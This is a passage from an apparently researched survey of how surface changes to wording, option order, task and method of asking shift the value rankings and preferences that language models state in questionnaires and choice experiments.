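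Omission bias may reflect a moral view rather than a measurement error. Many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and a respondent who holds that view should treat acting and not acting differently. Swapping the two in a question can therefore change the moral question as well as its wording. However, because of the bias, a score for altruism also measures a preference for inaction, unless the questionnaire balances altruistic choices that require action with ones that require inaction.

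A second bias, towards answering "no", is harder to defend. Cheung and colleagues asked about the same decision in opposite ways, and most of the models leaned towards "no" both times. 404 Media gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. One question is whether to leave the call and help, and the other is whether to stay on the call rather than help. A model that answers "no" to both rejects the only two options.

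A surface change to a question can reverse a model's apparent ranking of two values. Suppose a model favours helping the roommate 60% of the time, but a bias towards "no" lowers the chance of "yes" by 15 points on either question. When asked whether to leave and help, it says yes 45% of the time, so it appears to put the meeting first. When asked whether to stay, it says yes only 25% of the time instead of 40%, so it appears to put the roommate first by three to one.

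In everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, the yes-no bias ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points across the four models. People also showed the bias, but at 4.6 points it was less than half that of the least affected model. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), reports 491 human participants in this experiment and 474 in a preceding test of reworded dilemmas.

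The last experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of both biases: one trained as a chatbot, one without that training, and Centaur, which was trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed the biases strongly. This suggests that chatbot training introduced them, although the evidence comes from one family of models.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, the 2026 follow-up that separated the effects of the answer words and their order, found that newer models can have a related bias that yes-or-no answers don't reveal. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased when it answered "yes" or "no", but when the letters A and B stood for the two verdicts, it leaned towards affirming whatever the question proposed, by 0.42 out of a possible 1. A check that only reversed the question and kept "yes" and "no" would have missed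 this bias. Reasoning helped in some cases, reducing the yes-no bias of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.70 on the same scale, but in other models it removed one kind of bias and left another.

The wording affected answers most on dilemmas where a model's numerical ratings of the two actions were nearly equal, and less where the ratings were far apart. Yes-or-no questions are therefore most likely to give wrong results when the choice between two values is close. In the follow-up, models also stated their decisions in their own words, and two other models classified the replies. Both classifying models found a clear decision in 97.5% of about 23,000 replies, and the results correlated well with the numerical ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas. The agreement may be weaker on unfamiliar dilemmas, because the 18 tested were well known and many may have been in the models' training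 data.

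## How much of the value ranking survives

A value ranking can survive many changed answers because each value's score averages several answers. If a rewording raises one answer about benevolence and lowers another, benevolence may keep its rank.

### A chat before the questionnaire

In 2024, Kovač and colleagues tested whether a model keeps its ranking of values after an unrelated conversation. A second copy of the model played a human user and opened with a request about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. After three more messages, the researchers inserted one of Schwartz's 40 portraits as the user's next message. They did this separately for each portrait so that no answer could influence another, then correlated the model's rankings of the ten values after different topics. They repeated the experiment with 50 orders of the answer options and calculated the correlations within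 each order, so that option order would not affect the comparison.

The table gives the results for models that were not given a character to play. The last column shows how many places a value typically moves (the root-mean-square change), which for ten values with a rank correlation of $\rho$ is $\sqrt{16.5(1-\rho)}$.

| Model | Correlation between topics | Typical move |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.84 | 1.6 places |
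| Qwen-72B | 0.73 | 2.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.48 | 2.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 0.47 | 3.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, text-completion version | 0.17 | 3.7 |
| Two random rankings | 0 | 4.1 |

Even in the steadiest model, a value typically moved one or two places after a change of topic. Across the 21 models, the Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families were more stable than Llama 2 and Phi. Size did not explain the difference, since Zephyr was more stable than the larger Llama 2 model with a tenth as many parameters. Every model trained to follow instructions or to chat had a more stable ranking than its text-completion version.

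For comparison, Kovač and colleagues took correlations from two studies of people, 0.66 for children between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.59 for adults between 20 and 28. Since those people had years to change, the comparison is of little use for judging Mixtral but more useful for judging the models that still scored below the human figures.

The models did worse when they played characters and the researchers ranked the characters on each value. Mixtral again had the highest correlation, at 0.43 for characters from Tolkien's books and 0.50 for real people. The human studies found correlations of 0.57 and 0.66. In conversations of 43 messages instead of three, Mixtral's correlation for the Tolkien characters fell from 0.42 to 0.15 because the characters drifted towards the same values.

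These correlations reflect both the effect of the topic and random variation in the chats, and the models are now several generations old. The wording of the portraits stayed the same throughout, so the experiment does not show how paraphrasing them would affect the results.

### A new wording and a new writing task

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (June 2026) compared the effect of rewording with that of a new task. Five models compared 15 countries two at a time on four subjective traits, such as which country has better vibes, and two factual ones, such as life expectancy. They did this while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. The models could reason at some length before choosing, and they saw every pair in both orders.

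The researchers tested rewording only on Llama-3.3-70B. They ran 63,000 comparisons for each wording, covering all 105 pairs of the 15 countries across six traits and five settings, with 20 repeats of each. The rewording was slight. For example, the new prompt had the model "composing" a Reddit post instead of "writing" one, and the trait stayed the same.

| Change | Average Spearman correlation | Average move, out of 15 places |
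|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 0.8 instead of 1 | 0.993 | 0.21 |
| New wording | 0.985 | 0.36 |
| New writing task | 0.924 | 1.03 |

The temperature row can roughly substitute for a retest baseline, because it compares two runs with identical prompts and nearly identical settings. By that standard, more than half of the movement after rewording would probably have occurred without it. The new-task figures come from the four subjective traits, where rankings moved more. On those traits, the published correlations for rewording average 0.98, so the gap between rewording and a new task remains large.

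Tests of individual countries' ranks gave a similar result. Rewording changed a country's rank significantly in 8.9% of tests, while switching to a new task did so in 35.6%. The largest move after rewording was four places, for one country's rank on "cooler people" in the news article.

On the subjective traits, Llama favoured richer countries under both wordings and in every setting, but the strength of this preference also varied much more with the task, by up to fourfold, than with the wording. Under the original wording, Llama ranked richer countries above poorer ones by an average of 2.68 places with no writing task, but by only 0.67 places in the video script. Under the rewording, these gaps were 2.41 and 1.00.

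A model's value ranking may be very stable across several paraphrases of a bare question but change when the model is writing something for a user. That change isn't necessarily an error, as a change caused by rewording would be, but it limits what a robustness check can establish.

### The same order with different amounts

Some studies also measure how strong each preference is, such as by how much money a model would give up for something. These amounts can change a lot while the ranking stays almost the same.

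Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose hotel rooms for a user. Each of 240 questions offered two rooms that differed in price, floor, view and other features. The researchers fitted a standard economic model of choice, which gives each feature $k$ a weight $\beta_k$ and each extra Hong Kong dollar of price a weight $\beta_{\text{price}}$. The amount a model is willing to pay for the feature is then

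$$\mathrm{WTP}_k = \frac{\beta_k}{|\beta_{\text{price}}|}.$$

If a new prompt makes the model half as sensitive to price and changes nothing else, every amount doubles and the order of the features stays the same.

The table gives the amounts in Hong Kong dollars before and after the researchers swapped rooms A and B in every question. It leaves out floor level, whose rank depends on whether one counts a single floor or all sixteen between the lowest and the highest.

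| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 → 1,529 | 1,349 → 1,473 | 849 → 725 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 → 1,234 | 712 → 747 | 439 → 403 |
| Smartphone for guests | 1,287 → 1,259 | 377 → 378 | 128 → 190 |
| Harbour view | 511 → 193 | 116 → 365 | 264 → 241 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 → 517 | 304 → 211 | 165 → 157 |

Club access ranked first in all three models, whichever room the prompt listed first. Lower in the ranking, features with similar prices changed places. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.9 for GPT-4o and Gemini and 0.8 for Llama, but GPT-4o's price for the view tripled. Part of that increase is imprecision, because the weight for the view in GPT-4o's first set of choices was not significantly different from zero.

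Reusens and colleagues also tried three paraphrases. The amounts varied little in Gemini, more in GPT-4o and most in Llama, where some became negative. The researchers plotted the spread of each amount but did not report how the order of the features changed.

Very large amounts are also unreliable because they exceed any price difference the models were shown. Rooms cost between 1,600 and 3,200 dollars, so two rooms never differed by more than 1,600. Llama's 1,874 dollars for club access is therefore an extrapolation. When the prompt described the user as a business traveller whose company was paying, GPT-4o's amount rose to 12,730 dollars, which mostly means that price had almost stopped affecting its choices. Even so, club access stayed first and the view last among the five features.

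Description length had a strong effect. Removing the mention of breakfast and cocktails roughly halved the value of club access in all three models. Adding two sentences about sunsets and famous people's boats nearly doubled the value of the view in Gemini and more than quadrupled it in the other two. If the other amounts stayed the same, the longer description would move the view from last to second in GPT-4o, and the shorter one would move club access from first to third in Llama. These edits change what the user is getting as well as the wording, but a study that describes one value more vividly than another could produce the same distortion.

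*LLMs Contain Multitudes* similarly found that the order in which models ranked outcomes changed less than the relative values they gave them. The five models also compared 50 outcomes, including sums of money, lives saved and a nuclear war. The order of the outcomes correlated at 0.96 on average between writing tasks. Dividing one outcome's utility by another's gives an exchange rate. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. For one pair in twenty, it was at least 38 times the lowest, although ratios that large can arise because one utility is close to zero. Comparing the settings two at a time gives a typical factor of 1.55, which is a better estimate of the effect of a single change of task.

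*GYROval* had twenty models choose between two defensible actions in scenarios based on the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. The models ranked in largely the same order across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, although their scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. On this test, a claim that one model is more secular than another is therefore safer than a claim that a model takes the secular option 60% of the time.

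### Questionnaires, choices and free answers

Rankings from scenarios seem less sensitive to the prompt than rankings from questionnaires. *Knowing But Not Doing* (January 2026) found that value scores varied across prompts by 9.3% on the 40-portrait questionnaire but by only 2.5% on 15,000 multiple-choice scenarios based on Reddit posts. In two other tasks, the prompt named a value and the model had to pick the matching action, either as itself or as someone who held that value. Accuracy varied by 1.8% and 1.7%, but these tasks test whether a model recognises a value, not whether it prefers it.

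The scenarios' advantage may come from their number. Only about four of the forty portraits describe each value, while each value was an option in about 6,000 scenario questions. Opposite changes cancel out far more completely over 6,000 questions than over four. A fairer test would compare the portraits with scenario scores based on only four questions per value.

The five questionnaire prompts also differed in meaning, so the 9.3% includes some changes of meaning as well as wording. One prompt asked how much each portrait was like the model. Another asked how well the portrait matched the model's "reasoning patterns" and renamed the points on the scale, and a third asked for "personal feelings". Translation had a surprisingly small effect by comparison. Value scores from the English and Chinese questionnaires correlated at 0.95 or higher in all ten models.

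A ranking can be stable within one method and still change with another. The models' profiles from the portraits correlated with those from the scenarios at only 0.32 on average. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.41, for the people who took both tests, so the mismatch is not unique to language models.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, August 2026) compared three methods of eliciting values on the same 5,144 situations, so the subject matter did not differ between methods. It tested 35 versions of open-weight models at temperature zero. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them in both orders, and wrote its own response without seeing any options. Other models then identified which of Schwartz's values each response expressed. Seventeen versions gave enough usable answers to compare all three methods.

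| Methods compared | Median rank correlation | Typical move, out of ten places |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 | 2.1 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 | 2.9 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 | 3.1 |

Ratings and choices probably agree best partly because both use the same prepared responses, with the same value labels. Each free answer needs its own labels, and the labelling was unreliable. Two of the labelling methods correlated at only 0.31 on identical answers. Chetvergov and colleagues treat the correlations as exploratory because too few of each model's answers received value labels to meet their requirement. According to *GYROval*, agreement was even worse between the 40 portraits and free answers, with a median correlation of 0.04 across 14 versions, about what two unrelated rankings would give.

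The models were more consistent in what they chose than in the values those choices seemed to express. When they later compared their own free answer with a prepared one, all 17 versions with enough data preferred their own, usually whichever answer came first. They still showed position bias. Of 18 versions with enough data, ten leaned towards option A and eight leaned away from it, by up to 16 percentage points.

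An earlier study, *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025), found better agreement between two very different sets of prompts. It inferred five values from models' replies to psychological questions and, separately, from their replies to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The two profiles of the same model correlated at 0.87 on average. But both came from written replies, so the method of measurement stayed the same. A high correlation is also more likely to arise by chance with five values than with ten.

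### Trying to change the ranking

*Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, subtitled "LLM Value Rankings are Not Stable", makes the strongest claim that value rankings are unstable. Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried six methods of changing the rankings of eight models, including direct instructions, worked examples, persuasive arguments and a persona to adopt. Placing the model in a scenario worked best. Unlike a paraphrase, these prompts give the model a reason to answer differently, and a model that changes its ranking when told to may just be following instructions.

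Tang and colleagues also found that large models were much easier to influence than small ones. This is compatible with the evidence that larger models are usually steadier when a question is reworded, because a model that understands prompts better should respond more to changes in their meaning and less to changes in their form. The country comparisons fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the writing task, and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the five models, was the least.

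Researchers therefore have to report stability under persuasion and stability under paraphrase separately. Tang and colleagues' result should worry a developer who wants a chatbot to keep its priorities when a user argues against them, but it gives a researcher little reason to distrust a ranking from a neutral questionnaire.

### The ends and the middle

The top and bottom of a ranking generally change less than the middle. Club access stayed first when the rooms changed places, while the features below it swapped ranks. Among the 50 outcomes, nuclear war and mass extinction stayed near the bottom for every model, whatever the writing task. On the 40 portraits, the ten models in *Knowing But Not Doing* consistently ranked self-direction, universalism and benevolence high, and power, achievement and tradition low.

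The size of the gaps between scores explains much of this. Suppose each value's score varies independently between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.37 points, roughly that of the portrait scores. The table shows how often a new wording would then reverse the order of two values.

| True gap between two values | Chance that a wording reverses them |
|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 35% |
| 0.5 points | 17% |
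| 1 point | 3% |

These chances are somewhat too high if a wording tends to raise or lower all the scores together. A value at the top or bottom of the ranking also has only one neighbour, so fewer small changes can move it.

High overall correlations come mostly from large gaps in value between outcomes. Models will rank a cure for Alzheimer's disease above a nuclear war under almost any prompt, and a list with many such pairs will have a high correlation even if similar outcomes change places. The 50 outcomes correlated at 0.96 between writing tasks, but 60.8% of them changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The correlation was only 0.88 among the 14 outcomes about saving or extending lives in different regions, which resemble the comparisons behind Mazeika and colleagues' ranking of lives by country. For one model, Qwen3-30B, the correlation among these 14 outcomes fell to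 0.42 between the two tasks that differed most.

Comparisons that matter for safety can be among the less stable ones. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other three tasks. A researcher who used only one of these tasks could have reached an alarming or a reassuring conclusion, depending on the task.

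Averages over many simulated respondents are also steadier than single profiles. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) had models answer a questionnaire as if they were many different people. The average order of values was similar across prompts and close to the order found in human populations. But with a bare questionnaire, a model often either gave nearly the same answers for every simulated person or contradicted itself on questions about the same value. An average ranking can therefore look sound even when it is built from unrealistic individual profiles.

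There is still little direct evidence on paraphrase alone. The correlation of 0.985 comes from one model, one light rewording and a ranking of countries, and the researchers did not repeat the test on the 50 outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities correlated strongly after small changes to the prompt, but their 500 outcomes also include many pairs that are far apart in utility. For Schwartz's ten values, no study appears to have reported how well one model's ranking correlates across paraphrases when everything else stays the same. Kovač and colleagues changed the preceding conversation, Chetvergov and colleagues changed the method of answering, and *Knowing But Not Doing* measured the variation in scores without showing which values changed places.

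## Why surface changes move stated values

Rewording or reordering a question changes only some answers. A simple model of a single choice predicts which answers are likely to change, but does not explain why presentation has any effect.

### A model of one choice

Suppose a language model chooses between two options, $x$ and $y$. The log-odds of $x$ are the natural logarithm of $x$'s probability divided by $y$'s. They are zero for an even split and positive when the model leans towards $x$. Let $d$ be how much the model favours $x$ for its content, and $b$ the boost that an option gets from its presentation, for instance from coming first. Swapping the options gives the boost to $y$, so $b$ changes sign:

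$$\ln\frac{P(x)}{P(y)} = d + b \;\text{ with } x \text{ first}, \qquad \ln\frac{P(x)}{P(y)} = d - b \;\text{ with } y \text{ first}.$$

The more likely choice flips only if $d$ is smaller in size than $b$. The table shows what a boost of 1 does to three choices.

| $d$ | Probability of $x$ when first | Probability of $x$ when second | Does the more likely choice flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 38% | Yes |
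| 2 | 95% | 73% | No |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | No |

Flips therefore occur mostly where the model is nearly indifferent. In the middle row, the more likely choice stays the same, but sampled answers would still differ noticeably between the two orders.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use the same idea to estimate twelve models' attitudes to financial risk. They present each pair of portfolios in both orders and average out the boost. They also prove that a language model's sampling rule is identical to a standard economic model of choice, in which a chooser adds random noise to each option's utility and picks the option with the highest total. The logits correspond to the utilities, and the temperature sets the size of the noise.

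*Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) offers a more general theory from research on shoppers. A product has utility $u(x)$, and displaying or recommending it adds a boost $v(x) \ge 0$. If listing an option first has the same kind of effect, the log-odds of choosing $x$ over $y$ are $u(x)+v(x)-u(y)$ when $x$ comes first and $u(x)-u(y)-v(y)$ when $y$ does. This reduces to the simple model above when the boosts are equal. When they differ, averaging over both orders gives $d + \tfrac12[v(x)-v(y)]$, so part of the order effect remains.

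Cheung and Masatlioglu give an example of data that would refute the theory. In their example, shoppers choose a product 70% of the time when nothing is on display, 45% when either of two rivals is, and 10% when both are. Each rival's display alone draws away 25% of shoppers, so under the theory the two together can draw away at most 50%, and the product should keep at least 20%. A figure of 10% would mean that the displays strengthen each other. Researchers could run the same check on a language model by recommending one or two of the options in the prompt.

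### Close choices

Buchanan and Foster tested near-indifference directly on seven open-weight models. They compared three kinds of portfolio pairs, 1,260 of each, and counted how often a model chose the same position when the two portfolios were swapped.

| Pair of portfolios | Average size of $d$ | Position decided the choice |
|---|---|---|
| One has a higher return and a lower risk | 6.1 | 0% |
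| The higher return comes with a higher risk | 4.2 | 14% |
| The estimated utilities are equal | 1.8 | 42% |

Flips become rarer as $d$ grows unless $b$ grows with it, so the result mainly shows that $b$ does not grow as fast as $d$. In the last row, $d$ would be zero if the estimated utilities were exactly right. It averages 1.8, so many of these pairs were not true ties.

The pattern also appears with longer lists. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) had models sort texts into up to 20 categories. When reordering the list changed a model's answer, at least one of the two answers was among the model's three most probable options more than 90% of the time. Answers changed more often when the model was less certain.

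But $b$ can change for the same model from one set of comparisons to another. In the portfolio study, Qwen3-8B favoured the first option on one set of pairs (0.30) and the second option on ten randomly drawn sets (−0.99 on average). *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found a similar change between two studies of political statements. Swapping the order of the statements flipped 8.8% of choices in one study and 8.5% in the other, but the tested model leaned towards the second statement in the first study and hardly leaned either way in the other.

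The main evidence against near-indifference comes from older models. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave nine models American survey questions in original and altered forms, and sampled 50 replies to each. People change their answers less when they are confident, but in seven of the nine models, uncertainty about the original question did not predict how far the answers moved. In the other two, the relation was weak. The measure tracked only one or two options per question, so it could have missed some changes, but near-indifference should still have produced a clearer pattern. Near-indifference is also a hard way to explain the strong yes-no bias in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared even on dilemmas where the model's ratings were far apart.

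### Habits from training

When a model is nearly indifferent between answers, a boost to one of them can change which it states. One possible cause of the boost is training that teaches the model to favour certain tokens, positions or formats.

A calculation can separate such a habit from random choice. If order has no effect, swapping two options is the same as asking again, and the two answers should differ at most 50% of the time. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) applies this ceiling to models that judge other models' answers. A Gemma model exceeded it, and the study estimates that the model chose the first option about 88% of the time. A model that did this regardless of content would reverse its verdict in about 79% of pairs. The Llama and Qwen judges stayed below 50%, so their reversals could come from either the habit or random choice.

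Models often favor an option because of its position rather than its letter. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model choosing the best image from a small set still picked the first one 51.8% of the time when meaningless codes replaced the letters, compared with 27.8% by chance. Buchanan and Foster likewise found no meaningful difference when they used random tokens as labels.

The best evidence that training causes these habits is that training can change them. The models trained on numbered opinion questions learned to favour certain option numbers, and chatbot training seems to have given Llama 3.1 its bias towards "no". Buchanan and Foster used training to remove a bias towards the first option. One method of training Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen attitude to risk left it picking the first option 57.3% of the time, while a second method, which included terms aimed at position bias,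 reduced this to 49.9%.

By contrast, the estimated position bias $b$ grew in four small models when asked to explain themselves first, rising from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. But once a model has written out its decision, the log-odds of its final letter tend to be large anyway, so a larger $b$ does not necessarily mean more flips.

### Recognising the questionnaire

Training can also make answers look more stable than they are. A model may identify which value a question measures and answer every question about that value alike. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, first released in September 2025, tested this on eight open models. It compared how the models responded to Schwartz's portraits with the probabilities they gave to 520 prepared replies to real requests, such as a question about a dispute with a friend. Earlier research with human raters had linked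 many of the replies to particular values.

The models' value rankings from the 40-item and 21-item portrait questionnaires correlated at 0.74 on average, but the rankings from the 40-item questionnaire and from the reply probabilities correlated at only 0.31. On the portraits, the value each item represents explained 53% of the variance in ratings, compared with 23% expected by chance. For the replies, it explained no more than expected by chance.

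The researchers then asked seven of the models whether a given item measured a particular value or personality trait. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, the models averaged 0.69 for the 40 portraits and 0.09 for the realistic replies. To see whether this recognition mattered, the researchers reworded the portraits and a personality questionnaire to be less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

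| Questionnaire | Variance explained, original items | Variance explained, rewritten items | Models in which it fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 49% | 24% | 8 of 8 |
| Schwartz's portraits | 53% | 43% | 5 of 8 |

The drop for the portraits could be due to chance ($p = 0.078$). But a comparison of four models before and after instruction training supports the same explanation. Training raised the explained share from 42% to 61% on the original portraits and left it at 45% on the rewritten ones.

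The realistic replies are a weak measure even for people. When human raters scored them, the value labels explained only 8% of the variance, against 2% by chance, so the low correlation of 0.31 is partly due to the replies themselves. Unlike the models' probabilities, though, the human scores showed some structure. A light paraphrase that keeps a telling word such as "loyal" or "rich" may leave a model's answer unchanged only because the word still signals the value to the model, so stability under such paraphrases is weaker evidence than it seems.

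### What a wording implies

Some changes that look superficial alter a question's meaning. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) replaced words in a knowledge test with synonyms, and the average accuracy of 23 models fell by 7.7 percentage points. Rearranging the sentences lowered it by only 1.6 points. They conclude that models rely on surface word patterns. But in one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Only the original is the name of Maslow's theory, so a well-prepared student might also get the question wrong.

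Grammar can also give a model a hint. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, rewrote up to 239 policy statements in several ways and had four models rate their agreement from 1 to 7. One statement was that event organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate. The table gives the typical difference, in points, between a model's average ratings of two wordings, calculated from the published variances.

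| Rewrite | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "make a request for" a certificate | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| "What" organisers can request "is" a certificate | 1.20 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| "It is" the certificate "that" they can request | 1.23 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The last version moved the ratings most in all four models. It suggests a contrast, as if organisers could ask for the certificate but not for other documents, and a person could reasonably respond to that difference. "Make a request for" implies no such contrast and had the smallest effect. This order is consistent with models responding to what a wording implies. But the versions with larger effects also change more of the sentence and sound less natural, so the same order could also arise if models respond to how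 familiar the phrasing is.

### Where rewording acts inside a model

In a July 2026 causal-tracing experiment, Huang and colleagues also looked for the effect inside the models. They ran a model on the original statement and saved its activations, the intermediate results that each layer passes on. They then ran it on the reworded statement, replaced one activation with its saved counterpart, and measured how much this reduced the difference between the two answers. They made all replacements at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer.

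Replacing a layer's full output worked best, and replacing only one component had a much weaker effect. Full replacement failed in the early layers but worked from the middle layers onwards. Success at the final layer is guaranteed, because the model calculates its answer from that output alone, but success in the middle layers is informative because it means the effect of the wording has probably reached the position where the model forms its answer by then.

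Huang and colleagues point out that the experiment does not show where the effect starts. It also does not show whether the cause is a habit or an implied meaning. Rewrites that kept the meaning and rewrites that reversed it, for instance by adding "not", produced similar patterns, so both seem to affect the answer through the same mechanism. Most of the evidence on meaning-preserving rewrites comes from Gemma 3 4B, because the larger models flipped their answers too rarely on these rewrites for the flips to be analysed.

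### People given the same changes

A rewording that changes both people's and models' answers is more likely to imply a difference in meaning, while one that changes only models' answers suggests a habit. Tjuatja and colleagues tested five alterations known to sway people, including reversed options and questions that begin "Wouldn't you agree", along with three kinds of typing error that people usually ignore. No model followed the human pattern on all five alterations, and typing errors significantly changed every model's answers. Llama 2 70B came closest to people, but typing errors still changed its answers in three of the five sets of questions.

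Chat training made the Llama 2 models react less like people to altered questions. The chat versions reacted less to leading wording than the text-completion versions did, but reacted more to typing errors in 23 of 29 comparisons. The study did not give the altered questions to people, so its comparison with them relies on trends from earlier research.

*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* gave the same altered instructions to paid annotators and five models. In one task, they rated how offensive a text was. For each text, ten people answered each version of the instructions, and each model answered each version 100 times. The table shows how far the answers moved from those given under the original instructions, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence.

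| Change to the instructions | People | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|
| A different conjunction | 0.31 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Typing errors in the labels | 0.29 | 0.09–0.51 |
| Labels in reverse order | 0.32 | 0.18–0.48 |
| A finer set of labels | 0.35 | 0.35–0.57 |

The human figures look high because ten answers give a noisy distribution, and different people answered each version. The trivial change of conjunction is a rough baseline. Reversing the labels added 0.01 above that baseline for people and 0.15 to 0.38 for the models. Typing errors in the labels added nothing for people in this task, though they had a small but significant effect when people classified emotions. Changing the set of labels shifted both people's and models' responses, which is reasonable because it changes the available answers.

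*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports a choice task in which people had a stronger position bias than most of the language models did.

### Do better models change less?

Survey experiments have mostly found that larger models give steadier answers when the question or the options change. The hotel-room study by Reusens and colleagues found the same when the order of the rooms changed. Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first room, Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker order bias, and GPT-4o had little or none.

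A model can flip less often than another without being less biased, because its preferences are stronger. In the portfolio study, Gemma 4 31B's position bias had a magnitude of 0.57, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. But an extra percentage point of expected return moved Gemma's log-odds by 1.48 and Llama's by only 0.04. Gemma's bias was therefore equivalent to about 0.4 percentage points of return, and Llama's to about 4.5. Position decided 4.4% of Gemma's choices between risk and return and 14.4% of Llama's. Model size doesn't fully explain this difference, since position decided 15.0% of the choices made by the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

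The bias also remains in more capable models when nothing else distinguishes the options. Given two identical portfolios, Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.000 on an index where 1 means treating both labels equally, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836. The bias makes no practical difference when the options are identical, but it could decide the choice between two values that the model ranks almost equally.

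Larger models can look steadier because they avoid taking sides. In the study of policy statements, flip rates, which excluded unclear answers, were lower in the larger Gemma and Qwen models, but these models also gave clear answers less often. Gemma 3 4B took a clear side almost every time, while the 12B version did so slightly more than half the time. For the "It is" rewrites, the variance due to wording was about a third of the variance between statements in both Gemma models, so the larger one was no steadier relative to its range of opinions.

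Other tests have found no steady improvement with size. Replacing words in the knowledge test with synonyms lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 11% of its original value and Qwen3-4B's by 15%, but it lowered Gemma 3 27B's score more than the 4B version's (12% against 10%). A July 2026 test of 14 models, on evaluations of honesty, persuasion and flattery, found no clear relation between capability and sensitivity to wording. That test used only seven base prompts and four replies to each variation, so it could easily have missed a relation.

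Results from newer models are mixed but fairly reassuring. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence, 12 of 15 models chose the first of two options between 45% and 58% of the time. Gemma-27B and two DeepSeek models chose the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. In the clinical dilemmas, which are closer to a test of values, rewording changed the answers of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about as much as repeating the same wording did. No study appears to have repeated these experiments on the strongest models of December 2026.

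### Three interpretations

Researchers disagree about what the instability means, and their explanations make different predictions. A model may have no stable values, stable values that questionnaires measure badly, or values that depend on the context.

| Interpretation | After a paraphrase | After a change of task or audience | Across methods of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stable values | Even clear choices flip | The ranking changes unpredictably | Rankings barely agree |
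| Stable values, badly measured | Mostly close choices flip | The ranking stays the same, apart from noise and bias | Rankings agree better as methods improve |
| Values that depend on context | Mostly close choices flip | The ranking changes in a repeatable way | Rankings agree if the context is the same |

Mazeika and colleagues make the strongest case for stable values. A single set of utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. In seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found that one ranking for each subject predicted 94.4% of the choices the researchers had set aside. But the researchers asked for those choices in the same way as the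 others, so the result cannot show whether the ranking would hold if they asked differently.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* disputes that a model's preferences come from a single ranking. Suppose a model picks $x$ over $y$ 70% of the time and $y$ over $z$ 80% of the time. If one noisy ranking produces these choices, the model should pick $x$ over $z$ at least 80% of the time. Seven open-weight models broke this rule too often for noise to explain, even with the prompt and order held fixed. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

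The study proposes that a model holds several consistent rankings and draws on one of them for each answer. Assuming several rankings often predicted new choices better than assuming a single one. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B and 2.6 for people. But the method also found about 4.9 rankings in OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations. City populations have a correct order, so the extra rankings must describe mistakes rather than competing values. Some of the rankings in the moral dilemmas could also describe mistakes.

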